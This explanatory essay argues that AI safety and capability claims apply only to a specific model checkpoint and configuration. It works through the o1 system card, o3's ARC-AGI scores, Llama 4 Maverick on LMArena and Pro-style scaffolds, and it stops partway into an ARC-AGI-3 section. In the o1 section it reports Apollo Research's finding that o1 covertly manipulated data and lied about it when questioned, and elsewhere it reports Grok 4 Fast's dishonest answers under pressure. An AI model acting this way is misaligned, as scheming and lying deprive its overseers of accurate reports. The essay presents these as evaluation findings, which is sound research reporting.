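# Scoping safety and capability claims to a specific model version or checkpoint

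## What a model version is and what a claim about it covers

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models under product names. They and outside researchers run evaluations, sets of tasks or questions that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. The results go into system cards (reports that developers publish on a model's testing, risks and safeguards), and from there into papers, news stories and policy documents.

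An evaluation runs on one set of parameters, in one setup, over a few days or weeks. The product name used to report the results usually covers many sets of parameters and setups. The scope of a claim is the version, configuration, tests and date it applies to, and is often much narrower than the product name suggests.

### From a training run to a product name

Training happens in phases, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives the usual order: pretraining on a massive, varied body of text, then midtraining on a smaller body with more code, mathematics and instructions, then post-training on a dataset that is often orders of magnitude smaller again. Post-training shapes how the model follows instructions and which requests it refuses. The developer saves copies of the parameters during training,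 and each copy is a checkpoint.

Most companies publish little of this history, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published nearly all of it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models under one family name, with a total of 380 checkpoints and 23 compressed builds. The team pretrained the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) and midtrained it on about 1.9 trillion more. It then trained five copies by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, each in its own domain, such as search or tool use. It merged the five into one set of parameters and trained the result further on demonstrations. Only the final checkpoint, together with its settings, is the release version that users receive.

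The model's capabilities differ a lot between stages. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, the 375-billion-parameter model passed 37.8% of attempts after midtraining, 46.1% after the merge, and 70.2% at release, after 8.6 more days of training. Part of the last increase came from learning the only command format the test software accepts, which had not appeared in earlier training. Unreadable responses fell from 3.26 per attempt for the merged checkpoint to 0.11 for the release version. As a measure of the model, the 46.1% score was therefore badly out of date by release.

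A checkpoint from the middle of a run can perform worse than a model that finished training on the same number of tokens. In *EvoLM* (2025), models fully trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens beat checkpoints saved at the same points of a 160-billion-token run, both on general tasks and on mathematics. Before a launch, evaluators may have only a near-final checkpoint, which receives some further training before release. They may also test a helpful-only version, which has had no refusal training, to see what the model can do when it does not decline.

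Many developers offer an alias, a product or API name that they can point to different versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the alias chat-latest was introduced on May 28, 2026, and switched to new models on June 24, August 6 and October 7. A test run on chat-latest in July and repeated in November would therefore run on different models. Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every Claude model ID since the 4.6 generation refers to one fixed set of parameters, and updates get a new ID, but some older models still have aliases that can switch versions.

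Anyone with a model's parameters can make a new version by training them further on new data, which produces a fine-tune, or by compressing them so that each number is stored with fewer bits. The 8-bit copy of the largest K2-Horizon model stayed within 0.7 points of the original on each of seven benchmarks, but the 3.7-billion-parameter model in the same family lost 6.9 points on average at 4 bits. Even a claim that compression does no harm therefore needs to specify which version it covers.

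### The parameters and what surrounds them

Users always interact with a model's parameters through a configuration: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's own), the tools the model can call, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through before it answers), the sampling settings and the safety filters. Longer tasks also use a scaffold, the software and prompts that let a model carry out a task over many steps. Model names don't reliably show these differences. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open Swiss model family, "thinking" is a setting that the user sends with each request, yet some hosting companies list it as a separate endpoint, so two names share one set of parameters, the reverse of an alias.

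Changing a model's configuration can move its score as much as changing its parameters. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks. Switching scaffolds moved the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. With all runs included, the gap is 14 points, which is still large, though the baseline scaffold also had slightly different tools from the other two. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results contradicted this. Published scores also differ by scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a software-engineering benchmark under one scaffold and 55.4% under another.

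How much the scaffold matters varies by test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different scaffolds rank the same models in a similar order. It estimated reliability at 0.151 on one web-browsing benchmark and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, both with wide uncertainty. It recommends testing under several scaffolds to support a claim about the underlying model, but treating the scaffold as part of what is being tested when the claim is about a product.

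Safety scores also change, but less predictably. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models. Two scaffolds barely changed the average score, while a third, which splits each question into sub-tasks, lowered it by 7.3 points. Under the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on a test of flattery, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better on the same test. Some of this is a measurement artefact, because the splitting dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the sub-tasks, and question format alone shifted scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. Scores can therefore change even when the model hasn't, which is another reason to record how the test was run.

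A model's behaviour can change even when its identifier does not. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while its ID and parameters stay the same, with minor effects on behaviour. Changes under a fixed name can also have larger effects. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded both models' handling of images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

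### Three types of claim

Whether a change to a tested system matters depends on what someone has claimed about the system. We can write the system as a pair (*w*, *c*), where *w* is the parameters and *c* is the configuration.

A **capability claim** ("can do at least this") holds if the model succeeds at a stated rate under at least one configuration. Weak testing may understate what the model can do, but it doesn't make the claim false. Starace notes that the evaluation group METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. The usual mistake is to test with an elaborate scaffold and then advertise the score to customers who won't have that scaffold.

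A **claim of absent capability** ("cannot do this even when pushed") is far more demanding. It has to hold for *every* configuration a determined user could put together, and also for cheap modifications of the parameters *w* if outsiders can obtain them. Nobody can test all of these. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, points out that safeguards left on during a test can make the model look less capable than it would be in the hands of someone who bypasses them. It also calls for reporting the best score alongside the average, since a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

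People often claim, without meaning to, that a capability is absent. For example, a cheap model might fail at diagnosis when tested without tools or reasoning, and the finding might reach a hospital as "AI cannot diagnose". *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of testing, and only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on.

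A **safety claim** ("rarely does this in use") is a claim that harmful behaviour stays below some rate in the configuration users get and across the requests they send. It needs to specify a number of attempts, because behaviour that is rare in one attempt can be likely over many. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the example of attacks that each succeed 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

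The same change can threaten one of these claims and leave another alone. The table gives rough expectations, not laws.

| Change | "Can do at least this" | "Cannot do this even when pushed" | "Rarely does this in use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training for skill | Usually survives | Threatened | Threatened |
| More refusal training | Threatened where the model now declines | Little affected, if the test already got round refusals | Usually helped, but needs a retest |
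| Better scaffold, new tools, more reasoning effort | Survives | Threatened | Threatened |
| Compression | Threatened, most of all in small models | Usually survives | Threatened |
| Weaker safety filter | Survives | Survives, if testers had the filter off | Threatened |

### What a scoped claim states

A claim that a reader can check has six parts:

- **The exact version.** This means a checkpoint or a fixed identifier, never an alias, and a statement of whether it is the release version. Sometimes the developer offers nothing fixed to cite: Starace found no way to pin Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beyond its preview name, and lists that as a risk to reproducing the study.
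- **The configuration.** System prompt, scaffold, tools, reasoning effort and sampling settings all belong here. So do limits on length. The K2 Team lists its 7-billion-parameter model at 44.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in one table and 39.1% in another, where the model could hold only a quarter as much text, and warns readers not to compare the two.
- **Safeguards on or off,** and how hard the testers tried to get round them.
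- **The tests,** with the number of runs and the spread of results.
- **The date.**
- **The conditions under which the claim lapses.**

Existing proposals support most of this. McCaslin and colleagues say a report should at minimum state which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the deployed version, and which safeguards were active. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether results came from a version other than the released model, and what caveats apply when somebody quotes them elsewhere. Lapse conditions are less familiar. McCaslin and colleagues ask for "falsification" conditions, which are findings that would overturn a report's conclusion. A lapse condition instead names changes to the model, and it can take effect without any new findings.

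Take an invented loose claim: "Model X is safe for release." A scoped version might run as follows.

> From March 2 to 13, 2026, we tested checkpoint X-0227. The release version, X-0309, has had one more week of post-training. We gave a helpful-only version of X-0227 web search, a code sandbox and maximum reasoning effort, with all filters off, and ran it ten times on 300 questions about hazardous laboratory work. Its best run scored 41%. Before testing, we set 60% as the level for concern. We also sent X-0309, with its filters on, 5,000 simulated user requests, and it gave harmful instructions in response to three. Finally, we ran X-0227 and X-0309, both with refusal training, on 100 of the laboratory questions, and their average scores differed by less than two points. These results are valid until September 1, 2026, or until we train X-0309 further, give it new tools, loosen its filters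 or publish its parameters, whichever comes first.

The longer text replaces the word "safe" with a claim that X-0227 lacks a capability, a safety claim about X-0309, and a small comparison linking the two. It is also easier to challenge than the loose claim, which gave a sceptical reader nothing specific to dispute. That reader can now see that nobody tested a helpful-only version of X-0309, and that two models which both refuse a question will get the same score on it even if only one is capable of answering.

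### From version A to version B

A claim can be scoped too narrowly. Nobody outside the company will use X-0227, and customers will run X-0309 with prompts and tools that no tester tried. A result that held only for the exact parameters and configuration tested would be almost useless. Every practical use of an evaluation applies its result to something that differs from what was tested, so the main question is what justifies applying a result from version A to version B.

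Evidence that carries a result from one model version to another is bridging evidence, named after the "bridging study" in drug regulation, which extends trial results to a new population. It is needed even when only a week of a months-long training run separates the two versions. In the K2-Horizon case, about that much training took one model from 46.1% to 70.2%. When a developer has tested only a version other than the deployed one, McCaslin and colleagues ask for an estimate of how much the two differ in capability. The developer could run both on a benchmark that neither has nearly mastered, or describe the differences in training and their likely effects. McCaslin and colleagues also accept a brief description in words, because the field has no well-established method for making the estimate.

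## The OpenAI o1 safety report and its two checkpoints

On December 5, 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. It replaced o1-preview, released that September. The most important results in o1's system card, published the same day, were risk ratings under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks. A Safety Advisory Group rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: hacking, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. The group rated o1 Medium for weapons and persuasion and Low for hacking and autonomy, the same as o1-preview.

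Two weeks later, OpenAI spelled out that the tests behind these ratings had used a different checkpoint from the one it released.

### How the card changed

In the original card, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models", and that scores in production might vary slightly with the final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. One sentence on page 15 describes the model in the Preparedness tests as "near-final", and page 13 mentions that METR had worked with an earlier checkpoint. But OpenAI didn't explain what training came afterwards, or which version it had used for the other evaluations.

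In the report, o1 scored lower than o1-preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts per task, o1 solved 46% of the high-school tasks, 13% of the college tasks and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, asked online what OpenAI had done to make the model worse, and guessed that it had compressed o1 too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the benchmarks on an earlier checkpoint instead of the release version. Roon said the earlier checkpoint was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than the preview in every way that mattered.

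Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, quoted this exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) and called the episode unacceptable. He had finished a first draft before he realised that many of the numbers came from another checkpoint. On December 11 he asked OpenAI which results reflected the released model, and two days later he still had no substantive answer.

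OpenAI launched an improved o1 on December 17 and added a section called "Scope of testing" to the online card on December 19. The revised card lists two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI used the release checkpoint for its safety evaluations (refusals, jailbreaks, invented facts and bias) and for the chain-of-thought and multilingual tests. It used the near-final checkpoint for the Preparedness evaluations and for external red teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke harmful behaviour.

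The page still has the sentence about the full family of o1 models, just above the list of checkpoints. It is also still dated December 5, and only a footnote gives the date of the new section. In another footnote, OpenAI excludes the December 17 model and any later updates. So by the time the company stated the card's scope, it had already launched an o1 that the card didn't cover.

The new section doesn't quite match the rest of the card either. OpenAI used another model to check 102,443 chains of thought for deception, and it flagged 0.17% of them. OpenAI presents this as a rate for o1 but explains in the same passage that the answers came from o1-preview, which is neither of the two listed checkpoints. The red teamers had access to various snapshots between October and early December, and the model in some of their transcripts is called "o1-redteam" in an appendix.

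Mowshowitz's reading shows how easily a vague scope statement can mislead a careful reader. On a set of difficult harmful requests, o1 responded safely 92% of the time and o1-preview 93.4%, a small drop that may be noise. He also saw a substantial decline on StrongReject, a test of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Mowshowitz assumed that these results came from the old checkpoint too, and hoped the real o1 had reversed the decline. OpenAI later said they came from the release version, which people were already using.

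### Which results carry over

OpenAI "determined" that its near-final results still applied to the release on the grounds that the base model was the same and the later post-training was incremental, with improvements in following formats and instructions. The new section does not give scores for the two checkpoints side by side, which would have been the obvious evidence for applying the earlier results to the release.

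Mowshowitz objected that the results give a lower bound on capability, while deciding that a model is safe to release requires an upper bound. OpenAI itself describes its Preparedness results as a lower bound, because better prompting, other scaffolds or more training could bring out more capability. Testing a weaker checkpoint lowers that bound further. Roon had defended the tests as a way to certify that models aren't dangerous, rather than to show off what they can do. But that purpose makes the problem worse, because an old checkpoint is a poor basis for certifying that the release version isn't dangerous. It would be fine for showing off, since the release version will probably do at least as well.

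The near-final checkpoint and the release version share a base model. Since a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, this is a decent reason to think that incremental training added little knowledge of biology or cryptography. It is a much weaker reason to think that the two versions would perform alike on tests that involve many steps and tools. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, made its big late gain on command-line tasks without any change of base model.

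OpenAI attributed o1's lower hacking scores largely to o1-preview's better instruction following. The last round of training improved instruction following, so the later checkpoint might have scored higher. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. A version that handles formats better might have avoided some of them.

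OpenAI could have relied on o1-preview's rating, which was also Low. If poor instruction following explained the whole gap in hacking scores, fixing it would have brought o1 up to roughly o1-preview's level. But if Roon was right that the released o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way, the preview's scores aren't an upper bound on the released model's hacking ability either.

The consequences of an error depend on how close each rating was to the limit. If the release version had been Medium for hacking, OpenAI could still have deployed it. For weapons and persuasion, the near-final checkpoint was already at Medium, so a rise to High would have blocked the release. Most of the argument online was about hacking and machine-learning scores, but the assumption that the checkpoint's ratings applied to the release version mattered more for weapons. It is also more convincing there.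 OpenAI thought o1 couldn't help novices build a biological weapon because this takes hands-on laboratory skill, which a week or two of training in instruction following wouldn't supply. Mowshowitz would have been surprised by a High rating in any area. He was more worried that the same mistakes could one day hide a High rating in a stronger model.

Apollo Research, which red-teamed o1 for deceptive behaviour, found that it was capable of basic scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. A few clear cases are enough to establish this capability, and further training in following instructions is unlikely to have removed it. The measured rates are less likely to hold from one version to another. In one test, o1 secretly manipulated data in 19% of cases, compared with 26% for o1-preview. When questioned afterwards, o1 lied about this 99% of the time, compared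 with 71% for o1-preview.

The table gives a judgement on each group of results.

| Result in the card | Version tested | Does it hold for the December 5 release? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, jailbreak and bias scores | Release version | Yes, directly |
| 0.17% of chains of thought flagged as deceptive | o1-preview | Weak evidence, from an earlier model |
| At least Medium for weapons and persuasion | Near-final | Very probably |
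| Not High for weapons | Near-final | Probably, because the main obstacle was laboratory skill |
| Low for hacking and autonomy | Near-final | Doubtful, because later training helped with a known weakness |
| Capable of basic scheming | Near-final | Very probably, though the rates may differ |
| 6% of harmful-text attacks succeeded in a public jailbreaking contest | Near-final | Unclear, since better instruction following could help either the attacker or the safeguards |

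The hacking results are reasonable evidence of the minimum the release version could do, so Mowshowitz went too far when he wrote that we learn nothing from them. But they don't support the Low rating very well.

### Models that use more computation per answer

Mowshowitz also complained that he couldn't tell whether anybody had tested o1 pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation on each answer. In the notation of the previous section, a variant like this keeps the parameters *w* and changes the configuration *c*, so the question is whether the change in configuration matters, rather than a bit more training.

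The issue came up again in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card for Thinking alone. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of task, and that OpenAI had published no safety results for it. They had discovered the issue after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better, but they could find no official results to compare. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the day GPT-5.2 came out, introduces the Instant and Thinking versions.

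A commenter then pointed out that Pro is probably not a separate model. It seems to use Thinking's parameters with a scaffold that produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best. On this view, if a model is safe to deploy even when a malicious user builds a scaffold around it, OpenAI's own scaffold can't make it unsafe. Mahajan and the co-author added a prominent correction, accepting that Pro models were "probably just fancy scaffolding" and that others had noticed the missing cards as far back as o3-pro. They still recommended that outside groups test such releases, because users get the whole system, which can do more than the model alone.

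Both sides are partly right. Suppose Pro makes *k* independent attempts at a task and returns one. It can succeed only if at least one attempt succeeds, and a test that gives the model *k* attempts and counts any success measures how often that happens. In OpenAI's test, the near-final o1 solved 13% of professional hacking tasks in 12 attempts, so a version of Pro that picks from 12 or fewer attempts by that checkpoint can't be expected to solve more than about 13%, however well it picks.

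The limit no longer holds if the system makes more attempts, thinks for longer in each one, or lets one attempt build on another. METR's work on o1 suggests that selection within a task can matter a lot. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by adding a choice among six options at every step, o1 performed about as well as humans given two hours per task. Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's exact Pro scaffold, because the API doesn't reveal the reasoning that the scaffold selects from.

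OpenAI has tested some Pro variants on some risks. The GPT-5 system card defines gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with parallel computation. OpenAI treated the safety results for gpt-5-thinking as strong proxies for Pro and didn't rerun those tests, but it did run its biological tests on the Pro setting because the model was already near the High threshold. By GPT-5.5, it had a general rule of testing Pro separately where the extra computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. That is a sensible way to use a testing budget, provided the company reports which risks it checked. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made this point about o3-pro. He argued that the term is "system card" because the model isn't all that matters, and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so.

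### Later system cards

The card for o3-mini, which OpenAI released on January 31, 2025, was much clearer and included a scope section from the start (OpenAI, 2025). It again listed a near-final checkpoint and the launched one, but OpenAI had used the near-final checkpoint only for red teaming and for two persuasion studies with human participants. It ran all other evaluations, including the rest of the Preparedness tests, on the release version. This split is reasonable because a developer can rerun automated tests in the last days before launch, whereas human studies take longer to organise (the public jailbreaking contest for o3-mini had opened on January 4). OpenAI again justified carrying over the near-final checkpoint's results by saying that the later post-training was incremental and the base model was unchanged.

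The o3-mini card also warns that scores for the models it uses for comparison come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. In one test, users try to trick a maths tutor into revealing an answer that its system prompt tells it to withhold. GPT-4o withheld the answer 33% of the time in the o1 card and 62% in the o3-mini card, because OpenAI had trained it further in between.

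Other companies have been briefer. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says in one sentence that all evaluations were run on "a near-final release checkpoint". It doesn't explain how that checkpoint differed from the release version or why the results should carry over. xAI does offer some indirect support. It found Grok 4 Fast less capable than the earlier Grok 4 on dangerous tasks, so a small late improvement might not have pushed it past Grok 4.

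The configuration is harder to determine. xAI writes in one place that it reduces deception in Grok 4 Fast by telling the model to be honest in the system prompt, and in another that the deployed prompt has no such instruction. On a test of lying under pressure, the model gave dishonest answers 47% of the time without the instruction and 21% with it, so a customer would have to guess which figure applied to the product.

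By late 2026, OpenAI had become better at recording what happens after a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a dated change log. One entry corrects health-benchmark scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and others record added appendices on newer models and products. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now has a separate addendum for an October 29 update to GPT-6 Luna, the kind of change that was recorded in a footnote in 2024. But the opening sections of the Astra card report results under the product name and have no list of checkpoints like o3-mini's. Their note on versions is about the older models used for comparison.

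Last-minute changes still happen. In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. Testing is meant to lead to such fixes, but any refusal score from before the fix is for a different system from the one released.

Anthropic has started to give separate names to different configurations of a model. It describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block work in areas such as cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners get Mythos, without those safeguards. This is clearer than using one name for both, but a claim can still be attached to the wrong name. In the card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic credits both Fable and Mythos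 with the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released. That may well be true of the shared parameters, but a Fable customer presumably couldn't get the same results with the safeguards on. Anthropic (2026) corrected a simpler mix-up in April 2026, when it removed a quotation from the Claude Mythos Preview card a day after publication because the quotation had come from Claude Opus 4.6.

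Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes an argument that avoids Mowshowitz's objection to the o1 card. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts against its developers' or users' intentions), and it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall. Tests of a stronger model can put an upper bound on the risk from a weaker one, but not the reverse. However, a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task or more inclined to misbehave. Anthropic addressed the second possibility by checking separately that Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties.

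Outside evaluators, like developers, may test a version that differs from the one released. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. The institute had expected no model released that year to crack it. The model broke in on all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* reported. The result is strong evidence of the underlying model's abilities, and the institute called it a minimum. How much of that ability ordinary customers can reach depends on the safeguards,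 which this test left out.

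## OpenAI o3 and benchmark scores from an unreleased version

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with record scores on ARC-AGI-1, but the model it released under that name in April 2025 was a different one and scored much lower on that benchmark. With o1, o3's predecessor, the worry had been that the released model might be more capable than the checkpoint OpenAI had tested.

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find this easy. Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the benchmark's private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Language models did poorly, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

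ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published o3's scores and the test conditions in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The model scored 75.7% on 100 tasks that ARC Prize keeps unpublished so that developers can't train on them. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI chose the two levels of computation, which differed in how many answers the model sampled for each task. At the prices OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, the cheaper run would have cost about $26 per task and the other about $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

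OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported results for the released version.

| Version | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 score | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% | Within the leaderboard's $10,000 cost limit |
| Tested December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | Far over the cost limit |
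| Released April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% | |
| Released April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% | 7 of 100 answers missing and counted as wrong |
| Released April 2025 | High reasoning effort | No official score | 63 of 100 answers missing |

The best official score for the release was therefore 22.7 points below the cheaper December run. The seven missing answers could have narrowed that gap by at most seven points.

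The December post described the configuration carefully, giving the number of samples, the tokens used, the cost and the fact that OpenAI had trained the model on some of the benchmark's public tasks. But it called the system "o3", which was also the name of a product that didn't exist yet. That product did worse than the system tested four months earlier, although readers could reasonably expect it to do at least as well, since more training usually helps.

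### Five differences and one gap

ARC Prize listed five differences between the two versions, mostly relying on what OpenAI had told it:

- **Model.** The released o3 is a different model from the one tested in December.
- **Image input.** The December version handled only text, while the released one also takes images.
- **Computation.** The released o3 doesn't offer as much computation per answer as the December version had.
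- **Training data.** The December version had trained on ARC-AGI-1 tasks. OpenAI didn't train the released one directly on them, though some indirect exposure is likely because many of the tasks are public.
- **Product tuning.** OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version for chat and other product uses.

Any of these could have lowered the score, apart perhaps from image input, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each one did. In the notation used earlier, let *S*(*w*, *c*) be the score of parameters *w* under configuration *c*, with 0 for December and 1 for the release at medium effort. The gap splits into two parts:

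*S*(*w*₀, *c*₀) − *S*(*w*₁, *c*₁) = [*S*(*w*₀, *c*₀) − *S*(*w*₀, *c*₁)] + [*S*(*w*₀, *c*₁) − *S*(*w*₁, *c*₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of giving the December model less computation, and the second is the effect of then replacing its parameters with the released ones. Both contain *S*(*w*₀, *c*₁), the December model's score with the released version's computation, which ARC Prize does not have. Even with that score, the second bracket would combine the effects of the training data, image input and product tuning.

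We can't estimate the missing scores by using one version to predict how the other would respond to more or less computation, because the two had very different rates of return. For the December version, 172 times as much computation added 11.8 points. For the released version, going from low to medium effort added 12 points, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks medium effort cost only about twice as much as low.

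One possible explanation is that training data inflated the December score. ARC Prize reported at the time that OpenAI had trained that version on 75% of the public training set. The April post gives the figure as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which is less precise because the dataset also includes the evaluation tasks. The 100 scored tasks weren't in the public set, so the model hadn't memorised their answers, but it could still have learned the format and the common kinds of rule. Running the same model without the ARC training would test this, but ARC Prize said in December that it hadn't yet done so.

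The Information also reported that OpenAI had made major reductions to the December model to produce the chat version. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* repeated the report in August 2025 and noted that OpenAI hadn't commented. If this is true, computation and product tuning become more likely causes of the difference in scores, but the report doesn't show how much either contributed.

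### How ARC Prize corrected its record

On the day of the release, ARC Prize added a dated notice to the top of its December post, saying OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was not the version tested there. ARC Prize called the earlier version "o3-preview" in its April post, listed the differences and published the new scores. It kept the old scores, which were still accurate for the version tested. This is a better correction than OpenAI made to the o1 card, though the December post still has "OpenAI o3" in its title and through most of its text.

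At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those were correct. Quoted alone, the 82% would suggest that the released model had beaten the cheaper December run. Counting every missing answer as wrong would give about 30%, which is lower than the same model's score at low effort. Its score on all 100 tasks could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%, depending on how it would have done on the other 63.

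ARC Prize also had evidence that the 37 tasks were an easy selection. Answers that came back sooner were more often right, and the tasks with no answer tended to be ones that models using less computation also failed. ARC Prize therefore left the high-effort runs off the leaderboard and published the partial figures separately, with a warning not to report them as results. It still ranked the medium-effort runs, because seven missing answers can't change the score by much. Excluding the high-effort runs was right, but it left no official score for the setting closest to the heavy computation used in December.

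The new name made a practical difference when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and xAI's Grok 4 about 68%, so o3-preview was still top, as The Decoder noted. Anyone who took the December score as o3's would have concluded that GPT-5 was 10 points worse than its predecessor. Compared with the o3 that people could actually use, it was almost 13 points better. For a question about what OpenAI could build in late 2024, on the other hand, o3-preview's score is the right one. (The puzzle has since lost its interest as a contest: several models now score 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.)

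### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta had a similar problem in the same month, but over days instead of months. It released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose parameters anyone can download, and advertised a score on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The votes produce an Elo rating.

In the announcement Willison quotes in *llama 4*, Meta credits Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and in the same sentence gives a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Meta did disclose the version, but a performance-to-cost ratio is useful to customers only if the performance and the cost belong to the same model, and customers couldn't download the experimental one.

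The experimental version ranked second. The released version, which LMArena added after complaints, ranked 32nd when The Decoder (2025) checked on April 12.

Meta said that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. It had submitted the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the label was correct and that LMArena didn't expressly forbid customised models, but also that readers weren't told the results didn't apply to the freely available model. Readers could easily have taken "Experimental" to mean an early build of the same model.

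LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model for human preference. In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said it was changing its leaderboard policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible and prevent such confusion. It also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so people could see what voters had preferred.

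The fall of 30 places probably makes the difference in quality look bigger than it was. On the Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 50-point lead should win only about 57% of the time. Many models can fall within 50 points of each other, and The Decoder cautioned that the score differences were often marginal. It also noted some odd rankings, such as older Qwen 2.5 models above widely used Claude models.

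LMArena's "style control" setting, which tries to remove the effect of length and formatting from the votes, had corrected only part of the problem. With it on, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, still far above the released version's 32nd place. Testing the released version was still necessary.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

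In the o3 and Maverick cases, the parameters had changed, but in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got two very different scores on one benchmark because it ran in two scaffolds.

The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve all of the games.

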